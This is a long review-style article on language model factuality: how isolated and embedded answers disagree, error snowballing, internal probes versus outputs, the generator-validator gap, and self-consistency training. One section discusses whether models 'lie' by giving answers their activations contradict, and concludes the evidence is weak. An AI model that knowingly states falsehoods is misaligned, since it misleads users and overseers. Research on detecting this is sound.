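The 16 models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Most of them got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either format. All but the two smallest, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3 1B, did better on isolated questions. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for almost every model, while signed alignment was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51.

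Obaid ul Islam and colleagues seem to go too far in calling this level of consistency an intrinsic property of modern language models. They base the claim on the fact that alignment barely changed with model size, but some agreement arises by chance, and weak models get more of it. By definition, F_S + F_L = 1 + Align±, so the model with the lowest signed score averaged about 25% accuracy across the two formats, and the one with the highest averaged about 50%. If the results in the two formats were unrelated, a model that is right 25% of the time in each would still match on about 63% of facts (0.25² + 0.75²), and one that is right half the time would match on 50%. So an alignment of 75% is only modestly above chance for the weakest model and well above it for the strongest, which suggests that consistency does improve as models get better.

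### How much the isolated answers could add

These scores are enough to work out how often each answer is the better one. If the two answers differ in correctness on a share 1 − Align of the facts, then:

only the isolated answer is right = (1 − Align + F_S − F_L) / 2

only the embedded claim is right = (1 − Align − F_S + F_L) / 2

Suppose a model gets 45% of isolated questions and 40% of embedded claims right, with an alignment of 75%. These numbers are within the reported ranges but aren't the results of any one model.

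| | Embedded claim right | Embedded claim wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated answer right | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| Isolated answer wrong | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Always replacing the answer in the text with the isolated one would raise accuracy from 40% to 45%. For every 100 facts, this would correct 15 errors and introduce 10. A perfect method for choosing between the two answers would reach 55%, so always trusting the isolated answer captures only a third of the possible improvement. The rest depends on knowing when to trust it. No way of choosing would help with the 45% of facts that the model gets wrong both times.

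The real gain is probably smaller, because some of the apparent disagreement comes from marking errors. Gemini's marks matched a person's on 92.0% of the isolated answers and 94.8% of the embedded claims. If its mistakes in the two formats were independent, and as common on right answers as on wrong ones, a model with perfect alignment would still appear inconsistent on about 12% of facts. Correcting the illustrative figures for this leaves about 11% of facts where only the isolated answer is right and 6% where only the embedded claim is. The perfect chooser would then raise accuracy from 39% to about 50%. This correction may be too large, since an overly strict reference answer could lead Gemini to make the same mistake in both formats.

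The table also doesn't measure how often the two answers visibly contradict each other. Gemini marked a fact wrong if the long answer left it out, and in those cases the isolated answer adds information without contradicting anything in the text. The 45% in the bottom right cell would also include some contradictions between two wrong answers.

### Why accuracy fell during the long answers

The models got the first of the five requested facts right 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1% of the time, a drop of about five percentage points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model.

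The later questions may simply have been harder. When o3-mini wrote five questions about an article, it could easily have started with the most prominent facts and moved on to minor ones. The 51.3% accuracy on first questions suggests this, because it is higher than most of the models' overall accuracy on isolated questions, and a growing load can't explain why the first fact in a long answer would be easier than a typical fact asked alone. Comparing the models' isolated answers to first and fifth questions would test this directly, since load could not cause a drop in accuracy there. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues give accuracy by position only for the long answers.

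Combining the questions can also change what the model has to work out. The short version of the fifth Punic Wars question names Hannibal and asks what he crossed Italy with. In the long version, the same point refers only to "he", so the model has to identify the general first. But the fourth point mentions a Carthaginian general, which gives away half of the answer to the third point, where the model must name the two powers that fought.

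Some evidence also points against a general load effect at this scale. *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024) reviews earlier work in which models kept their performance when a prompt contained up to five separate problems, though mostly after seeing worked examples.

SLAQ also found that, within a long answer, a model was more likely to get a fact right if it had got the previous ones right. After one correct fact, it got the next one right 45% of the time, rising to 57% after four correct facts in a row. After one error, it got the next fact right 30% of the time, falling to 24% after three errors in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum and say it confirms the snowballing effect.

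But streaks like these appear even if no answer affects the next. Suppose half of the topics are easy for a model, so that it gets each fact right 60% of the time, and half are hard, so that it gets each fact right 20% of the time. A run of right answers is then a sign that the topic is easy, and the next answer is likely to be right as well. This gives nearly the same numbers:

| Earlier answers | Next answer right, SLAQ | Next answer right, example without momentum |
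|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Last four right | 57% | 60% |
| Last one right | 45% | 50% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | 26% |

SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics, so it contains such differences. Its streaks are consistent with snowballing but don't confirm it.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher can change an early statement and see whether later ones get worse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using biographies of 183 people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They made the first sentence of each biography false, for instance by moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let the model write the rest. The share of true claims in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the share across all sentences after the first rose slightly, from 90.8%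 to 91.2%.

They also measured how strongly errors cluster in unaltered biographies. They compared each claim with the average for its own biography, which removes the difference between easy and hard subjects. The correlation between one claim being wrong and the next being wrong was about 0.1, and it vanished for claims further apart.

These results are consistent with the snowballing experiment. Zhang and colleagues picked questions where a wrong answer needs a false claim to support it, but very little in an actor's biography depends on whether he was born in 1942 or 1943. The five facts in a SLAQ answer are also mostly separate, like the length of a war and the name of a general. Errors probably spread when a later claim has to justify an earlier one, and hardly at all when the two only share a subject. When a program checks a draft, asking about each claim separately should therefore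 help more with explanations and arguments than with lists of facts.

GPT-4o's biographies got less accurate as they got longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked for about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were true, compared with 90.5% when they asked for about 500. The amount of earlier text did not seem to affect accuracy. They also had the model write up to 500 words about a person's early or private life, then 200 words about the person's career. The career section's accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% however long the first section was.

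Their explanation is that the model runs out of facts it is sure of. A request for 400 words on one theme, such as early life, produced text 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than a request for 200 words on each of two themes. These differences are all small. Their automatic checker agreed with human annotators on only 89% of claims, so a half-point change means little, but a strong cascade of errors would still have been visible.

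Larger models show the same decline. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) split long answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and other models into single claims, and found that claims at the beginning were the most accurate. Systems that first looked up relevant text were more accurate overall but showed a similar decline. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors in summaries of long documents also tend to come near the end. The facts needed for a summary are in the document given to the model, so running out of remembered facts can't fully explain the decline there. Position in the answer may also affect accuracy.

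### Whether the model recalls the fact differently

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also looked inside four small Qwen models, to see whether the same parts of the network produce the isolated answer and the embedded claim. The parts they studied were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token's numbers separately. They used *ablation*, which means switching off one component at a time by setting its output to zero. They then measured how much this lowered the model's score for the answer token (its logit, the number from which the model computes the token's probability):

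importance = (original score − score without the component) / original score

For each token of an answer, they collected components in order of importance until the set recovered at least 90% of the original score. They then compared the set behind the isolated answer with the set behind the embedded claim. One measure divides the number of components the two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Others compare how the two answers rank all the components by importance. Because answers have several tokens and their wording differs, the researchers matched tokens between the two answers in the way that gave the highest total similarity.

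Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used 240 facts, half of which a model got right both times and half only once. The overlap averaged 0.316 for facts that were right both times and 0.272 for the rest, and five other measures also showed higher similarity when both answers were right. In the results section, a simple classifier using all six measures separated the two groups with 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The abstract, last revised in January 2026, gives 78%, as do the introduction and conclusion. The ranking of attention heads alone separated the groups slightly better than all six measures together.

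The experiment gives only weak evidence that a model goes wrong when it looks up the fact in a different way internally. Two right answers state the same thing, whereas a right answer and a wrong one usually state different things, and a network would probably use somewhat different components to write "1879" and "1880" even if it looked up the date in the same way. The overlap in components was also low in both groups, so the change of format seems to alter the set of components much more than the difference between success and failure does. Setting a component's output to zero can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the output with one from another prompt can give more precise results.

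Even a reliable version of this classifier would not help to correct a draft, because it estimates whether both answers are right or only one is, but not which one. Anyone who has both answers could compare them directly. The researchers also left out facts that the model got wrong both times, which a program could not do without access to the correct answers. The ablations took 768 hours of computing time on a high-end graphics processor.

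### When the surrounding text helps

SLAQ's models are small by current standards, so its results on which answer is better may not hold for the largest ones. The best evidence on those comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It shows the opposite failure, in which a model can supply a fact in the middle of a text but not when asked about it alone.

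They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, which averaged about 116 words and ended just before the answer. In a second version, they replaced its last sentence with a question. If the model gave the right answer more than half the time in either version, they counted the fact as *encoded*, or stored somewhere in the network. They then asked four isolated questions about the same fact. Two followed the order of the source text, for example asking where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed it, for example asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as *known* only if the model passed all four.

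The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered without reasoning first. This fell to 11% or 12% when they reasoned before answering.

The definitions exaggerate the gap, because a model counts as encoding a fact after one success out of two but as knowing it only after four out of four. Part of the gap comes from the reversed questions, which a program checking a draft could often avoid. But even on questions in the original order, when GPT-5 answered without reasoning, it recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. It failed on the isolated question for about one encoded fact in six, though it had succeeded with the original passage.

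The passages were accurate, human-written text, and the models had probably been trained on them. A model's own draft can contain mistakes, so it may help less. Still, writing a biography that resembles its training text could help a model produce the correct date even if it gets the date wrong when asked directly. A program that always used the isolated answer would then replace the right date with a wrong one. This risk is probably greatest for obscure subjects. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most popular pages but 63.3% of those from the least popular.

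Calderon and colleagues' results also suggest how to ask better isolated questions. When reasoning-trained models were allowed to reason first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed. Reasoning first also nearly closed the gap between the two directions for GPT-5. Changing only the wording made no significant difference. If a draft states that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a program should let the model reason and ask it where Oasis played its first gig, instead of asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

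A model that answers a question wrongly when asked it alone may need only the first token of the correct answer to get it right. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models this token after they had failed to produce the answer. In many cases they then completed the answer, and they often recognised it as correct, but they rarely found the right first token themselves. The token gives away part of the answer, so some of these successes may be guesses. Supplying the token also requires knowing the answer, so the technique can diagnose a failed recall but can't correct one.

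Isolated checks can also fail on true claims. Tu and colleagues took single claims from models' long answers, turned each into a question with a proposed answer, and asked the same model whether the answer was right, with "None of the above" as a further option. Even GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus accepted only about half of their own true claims on average. With the extra option, ChatGPT rejected many true claims that it had accepted without it, while its verdicts on false claims hardly changed. This happened more often with claims from later in the text. A program that deleted every claim the model failed to confirm would remove about half of the true claims along with the false ones.

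## Why judging an answer can be easier than producing it

The low acceptance rates that Tu and colleagues found are surprising, because judging an answer looks easier than producing one. A model has to pick "Paris" out of everything it could write to answer "What is the capital of France?", but it only has to choose between yes and no to answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" A model acts as a *generator* when it produces an answer and as a *validator* when it judges one. The *generator-validator gap* is the disagreement between what it tends to produce and what it judges correct. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a generator is also more likely to produce common wordings. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "heart attack", which is a likelier reply than "myocardial infarction", though a validator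 should accept both. Disagreement alone is not enough for a program that has a model check its own draft, because the validator also has to be right where the generator was wrong.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than their answers reveal. Because a single answer can vary with wording and sampling, they define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and score all the answers using information from the model:

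K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of pairs)

If K is 1, every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and they count the model as knowing the fact fully.

The result depends on where the scores come from. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model writes the answer, and another adjusts this for the answer's length. A third, P(True), is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe trained on the activations the model has after reading the question and a proposed answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* if K is clearly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

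In one of their examples, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
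| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma usually answers "BMW", and in 1,000 attempts it never wrote "Volvo Buses". When asked to judge the answers, it does better but can't separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives even the best answer a score below 0.5, so a program that kept only answers scored as more likely right than wrong would have kept none.

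The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a musician's records. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues took the most probable answer from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then sampled 1,000 more. Another language model graded the answers. If the reference answer was not among them, the researchers added it.

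The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. The average relative difference was 40% (for example, a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score. Even without a probe, therefore, these models were better at judging answers than at producing them, which matters more to someone who can only ask the model questions.

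For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. For 9%, the model never produced the reference answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required that the model never gave the correct answer in other words and that it assigned the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

Luck is an unlikely explanation when the correct answer is one of many candidates. But the probe had an advantage over the external scores because it learned from about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds. Gekhman and colleagues made sure the training facts did not reveal the test answers, but the probe could still have learned general clues, such as which kinds of company tend to be the right answer. They also tried only three external scores, while their definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external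 score. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to state seemingly hidden facts in the right context.

### Why probes and answers disagree

Early studies found that probes of models' activations were slightly more accurate than the models' answers, and some researchers concluded that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Cognitive Dissonance* on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were already old at the time. In one of their examples, a model answers yes when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe indicates no.

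They distinguished three kinds of disagreement. In *confabulation*, the model is confident in a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In *deception*, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is confidently right. They took this word from earlier papers, without implying that the model intended to deceive. In *heterogeneity*, the probe does better on some questions and the model's output does better on others.

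| GPT-J's accuracy | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True-or-false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% |

If models were generally lying, most disagreements between the probe and the output would be "deception" cases. These were rare on the web and science questions, where the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only the true-or-false claims produced a significant number of deception cases, and the probe also made many errors on those claims. The probe did better mostly because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. A weighted average of probe and output was also more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. If the probe had only exposed answers the model was holding back, adding the output should not have helped.

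Some of the probe's advantage probably came from its training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs, its output became more accurate than the probe on the science questions and the true-or-false claims, though not on the web questions. They also used only one prompt for each dataset, and the one for the true-or-false claims may have failed, since GPT-J's output did no better than guessing on them.

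Later work shows that a model can fail like this while its output probabilities still contain much of the right answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each one followed from a list of premises. Half were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. They also trained a probe and tested it on arguments with a different logical structure. The probe scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one 96.4% of the time.

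Next, they looked at the margin, the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO":

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The margin, m, ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 88.7% of the time, without a probe. When the model has to choose between the two words, it answers "YES" if m is above zero. Here m averaged 4.6 standard deviations too high and was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model answered "YES" every time. Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by subtracting a single number from m, which they had fitted on other logical structures. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it also moved the average margin to about zero.

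The 4-billion-parameter model needed no correction and answered 93.2% of the questions correctly. For this model, the probe's ranking score was 98.9%, compared with 97.9% for the margin. In these tests, the output probabilities already contained most of the knowledge that had seemed hidden, and the part that only a probe could read was smaller in larger models.

The same researchers also had models write their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. These models often failed by writing fragments, so a probe could seem to detect truth when it was only detecting unfinished sentences.

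A misplaced cut-off can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, though. K depends only on how the answers are ranked, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking. Unfinished sentences are also a less likely explanation, because the candidates were short names. Villuri and colleagues used artificial logic and maze problems, in which the prompt contains everything the model needs. The gap between activations and output may be larger when the model has to recall a fact, such as who made a bus.

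Other studies of probes have mixed results. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes trained to pick the right option were consistently more accurate than the model. A second set of probes predicted which option the model would choose, often with over 90% accuracy, so the activations contained both the right answer and a different one the model was about to give. But *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that a predictor trained on several models' past answers does about as well as a probe of the model itself. If so, a model's activations add little to what an outsider could learn about its correctness from its record. The same review cites a study in which a model's internal states looked the same when it recalled a wrong fact as when it answered correctly. Yang and Jia's probes, which tended to score uncorrected wrong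 answers as true, support this.

The easiest way to improve a model's judgments as a validator, before training any probe, is to compare its probabilities for "yes" and "no" and adjust the cut-off. A bad cut-off may partly explain why the models that Tu and colleagues tested rejected so many true claims. Villuri and colleagues could set the cut-off without labelled answers because they knew that half of the conclusions were valid. Someone checking a draft doesn't know what share of its claims is true, so they can't set it the same way.

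### What errors in generation imply about judgment

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that generating valid text is harder than recognising it, because a generator implicitly has to decide whether each possible reply is valid. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as the correct date is in autumn.

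Their theorem applies to *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to be helpful. For each prompt c, let V_c be the set of valid replies and E_c the set of plausible but wrong ones. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, which makes the model's task easier than it is in practice.

The next step turns the model into a classifier. It accepts a reply if the model would write it with a probability above 1 / min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test replies are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are wrong replies chosen uniformly at random. If err_iiv is the share that this "is it valid" classifier gets wrong, and err is the probability that the model generates a wrong reply, then:

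err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here max|V_c| is the largest number of valid replies to any prompt. The last term, δ, measures one kind of calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to all accepted replies with the total the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in a base model, because otherwise training could improve the model's predictions just by scaling the probabilities of all accepted replies up or down together.

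Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often. Each prompt has 364 wrong replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", though the training text always gives the date. The model has learned 60 of the birthdays. For the other 40 people, it assigns equal probability to each of the 365 dates.

The classifier's threshold is 1/364. For the 40 unknown birthdays, every date has a probability of 1/365, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the right ones. It therefore gets 40% of the valid replies wrong and none of the invalid ones, which makes err_iiv 20%. The accepted replies are the 60 known birthdays. They have 60% of the total probability in both the model and the training text, so δ is zero. The inequality gives:

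err ≥ 2 · 0.20 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 39.5%

The model's actual error rate is 40% × 364/365, or about 39.9%, just above the bound.

If the model answered "I don't know" for the other 40 people, it would make no errors. The classifier would still reject their birthdays, but it would accept "I don't know", which never appears in the training text. δ would then be 40%, and the bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore don't consider hallucination inevitable. Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know", although they argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving that answer no credit.

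The inequality implies that a calibrated base model must generate errors if it classifies poorly, but a model that classifies well can still generate many. For example, for each of the 100 people, a model might give a probability of one half to the right birthday and one half to one particular wrong date. The classifier accepts both dates and rejects the other 363. It accepts a randomly chosen wrong date only once in 364 times, so err_iiv is about 0.14%. The model still gives the wrong date half the time, even though δ is zero.

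The classifier scores so well because nearly all the wrong dates in its test are ones the model would never write. A filter that applied the classifier to the model's own answers would receive only the right date and the one wrong date that the classifier accepts, so it would catch no errors.

The theorem also doesn't cover a model that answers "Is this date right?" as a separate question, because the theorem's classifier uses only the probability that the model writes the reply. The Volvo example shows that a model can give an answer almost no probability as a reply and still judge it correct when asked.

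### How much models gain by filtering their own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured directly what happens when a model filters its own answers. The model answers each question 128 times and then judges every answer. If J is the average accuracy of a set of answers, the gain is:

gap = J(answers after filtering) − J(answers before filtering)

For factual questions, they used 3,610 items from a dataset called Natural Questions. The model labelled each of its answers "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" served as the score. They tried keeping only answers at or above the 80th percentile of the scores, and also keeping only those with a score of at least 0.8. The table shows the results for three Qwen2 models:

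| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Change, percentile filter | Change, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87% | +0.04 points | +0.02 points |
| 7 billion | 29.09% | +0.79 points | −0.05 points |
| 72 billion | 41.45% | +0.28 points | −0.05 points |

Filtering helped medium and large models with mathematics problems, and it raised the largest Qwen2 model's accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles by 17 percentage points, from 8.8%. Checking a completed Sudoku against the rules does not require knowing the solution. The models gained almost nothing on factual questions. Song and colleagues suggest that answering a factual question and judging the answer both depend on having learned the same fact.

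These were base models that judged each answer without reasoning first, so a better procedure might have produced larger gains. But the results from Gekhman and colleagues also suggest that the gains are small. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. *Majority voting*, which picks the most common of many sampled answers, reached 22.0%. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples reached 23.7%, even though the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions. When the researchers added the reference answer wherever it was missing, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time, but no filter can produce that improvement because the models never wrote the added answers.

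*On the Tip of the Tongue* helps to explain why a model can recognise a right answer and still fail to choose it. The researchers started some replies with the first token of the right answer, and others with that of a wrong answer of the same type to which the model had given about the same probability. For a question about an Olympic host city, these might be "P" for Paris and "L" for London. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B generate answers from 36 possible first characters and choose among them by its own score. The candidates included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but the method improved results only about as much as an ordinary search for high-probability answers. The right start usually scored higher than most of the alternatives but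 lower than the one the model already favoured, as with the wrong date in the birthday example.

These tests cover errors that a model makes when it answers a short question without an earlier draft, and it probably makes many of them because it doesn't know the answer. The lack of improvement on Natural Questions is therefore consistent with GPT-4 rejecting 87% of its snowballed errors.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), which trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, for example that something called Hoibalbali cures a fictional disease. The models consistently learned to judge these facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

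They found the same pattern for real facts in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people remember different scores, one of which is right, and GPT-5.4 judges each separately. If the judgments are independent, it accepts only the right score in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2%. In the rest, it accepts both or neither, which doesn't settle the dispute.

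Judging an answer was easier than producing it only for facts with moderate coverage in public text. For many old lottery numbers, the models could do neither, as Song and colleagues would expect, but for recent stock market prices they could do both.

The two studies also got their wrong answers from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, so a model with only a vague memory of a game could reject a score that looked unfamiliar. In the Natural Questions test, the model had to reject answers it had just produced. Calderon and colleagues also supplied the alternatives when they turned their reversed questions into multiple-choice ones. Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but on the multiple-choice versions they did about as well as on questions in the original order, or better. Davidson and colleagues did not test filtering,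 so their results don't contradict the finding that filtering barely helps with facts.

Models can also accept two incompatible answers. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models produced only the new one but still judged both correct. Similarly, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were more likely to accept a wrong song for a position on an American music chart if the song had held that position a week earlier or later. More reasoning did not solve the problem, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. A model asked to confirm an outdated fact in a draft may therefore miss the error, though an open question could bring out the current answer.

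## Training a model to write what it judges correct

If a model can recognise right answers that it would not have written, a developer could train it to write the answers it judges correct. The model's own judgments would provide the training signal, so nobody would have to label the data. Researchers have developed several methods based on this idea, each of which defines agreement between a generator and a validator differently.

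### Keeping the answers that both roles agree on

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but called "7+8=15" false when asked to judge it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models contradict their own answers in this way.

To measure how often a model agrees with its own answers, Li and colleagues designed tests in which the consistent reply is unpredictable. If they had only asked the model whether its answer was correct, a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. For arithmetic, they had the model write one correct and one incorrect answer, then judge them. For factual questions, they had it write a correct and a misleading answer, then choose between the two in random order. In their example, a model gives "Walter" as Bruce Willis's real first name and "John" as the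 misleading answer, then picks "Walter". Random replies would score 50%.

GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average over five tasks, slightly less than the older GPT-3.5 (79.1%). It scored 95.3% on factual questions but 52.0% on a task where it had to respond in character to requests that conflicted with the character's beliefs.

The 95.3% is weak evidence of accuracy. The alternative was an answer GPT-4 had deliberately made wrong, so the test doesn't show whether it can recognise its real mistakes. A model that had wrongly learned that Willis's first name was Bruno could write "Bruno", choose it again and count as consistent.

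To raise consistency, Li and colleagues collected a model's answers and judgments, discarded every case where the two disagreed, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The training maximises

log p(y_G | x_G) + log p(y_V | x_V)

where x_G and y_G are the generator's prompt and reply, and x_V and y_V are the validator's. They then used the improved model to produce a new set of agreeing pairs, trained the original model on those, and repeated this for a third round. The procedure needs prompts but no right answers.

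Discarding disagreements can improve the data if the validator is better than chance at spotting the generator's errors. Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the validator accepts 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. This leaves 42 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 78% of the training data is right. If it instead accepts 70% of both, the share of right answers stays at 60%.

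The table shows the results for Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after one round and after three.

| Task | Consistency | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 79.9 → 92.8 → 96.4 | 66.3 → 67.1 → 67.5 | 65.4 → 69.1 → 69.6 |
| Arithmetic | 62.9 → 82.6 → 96.5 | 66.8 → 71.5 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 86.9 → 82.9 |
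| Arithmetic with planning | 71.2 → 82.4 → 97.0 | 44.1 → 63.1 → 47.5 | 97.0 → 96.5 → 96.3 |
| Writing in character | 49.0 → 87.0 → 98.0 | 41.8 → 77.7 → 83.7 | 81.7 → 91.6 → 99.6 |
| Changing a text's style | 75.9 → 90.6 → 93.9 | 89.2 → 92.2 → 88.4 | 75.4 → 82.7 → 85.3 |
| Harmless replies | 51.6 → 79.7 → 82.8 | 75.4 → 86.6 → 83.7 | 85.7 → 96.2 → 96.7 |

The first round improved the generator on every task, and helped most with writing in character. But on factual questions, consistency rose by 16.5 points over three rounds while the generator improved by only 1.2 points. Training on all pairs, including those that disagreed, did slightly better, at 68.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that when one role is much stronger than the other, the agreeing pairs mostly reflect the stronger role, so only the weaker one improves.

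They also write that later rounds maintained the gains, but this isn't true of arithmetic with planning, where the model has to change one number in an equation to reach a given total. Between the first and third rounds, consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0% while the generator lost most of what it had gained. A developer without the correct answers to check against would have seen only the rise in consistency.

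The method was also less reliable on Alpaca-7B, a smaller model. On harmful questions, the validator was 85.1% accurate after training on only the agreeing pairs, compared with 89.9% after training on all pairs. Li and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's answers and judgments were too poor for their agreement to mean much.

### Comparing rankings instead of single answers

This method considers only the answers the generator gives. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *RankAlign* that the two roles should also agree about answers the generator could have given. For example, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but is unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". Conversely, its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it answers no when asked whether olives are fruit.

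They give each candidate answer a score in each role:

validator score = log(P(yes) / P(no))

generator score = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the answer's first token. Their measure of agreement is the correlation between the two scores, which is 100 if they rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. (Correlations usually run up to 1, but these papers multiply them by 100.)

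For training, RankAlign takes pairs of candidates in which the generator clearly prefers one, w, to the other, l. It then minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log P(yes | w) − log P(yes | l)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. The loss is small when the validator ranks the two in the same order as the generator. The main version of RankAlign therefore changes the validator to match the generator, although the researchers also tried the reverse.

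RankAlign raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average, across three small models and tasks that included word categories, synonyms and general knowledge. But when Rodriguez and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on general-knowledge questions, the correlation rose from 19.3 to 65.4 while the share of correct answers that the validator accepted fell from 64.3% to zero. The loss trains the model to rank answers but doesn't preserve the cut-off between yes and no, because it depends only on the difference between two log probabilities, which stays the same if both fall by the same amount.

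A new cut-off could fix that, but not the damage to Gemma 2 2B's generator, which shares its parameters with the validator. The generator's *mean reciprocal rank* on the same questions fell from 52.8 to 9.6. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, scaled so that 100 means the right answer always comes first.

Changing the generator to match the validator, which is closer to what a developer would want, raised the correlation less. It made correct answers rank higher on the word categories, where Gemma's mean reciprocal rank rose from 19.4 to 43.1, but lower on general knowledge in all three models. This is probably because every general-knowledge answer in the training data was correct, so training could rank one above another only by making some correct answers less likely relative to others.

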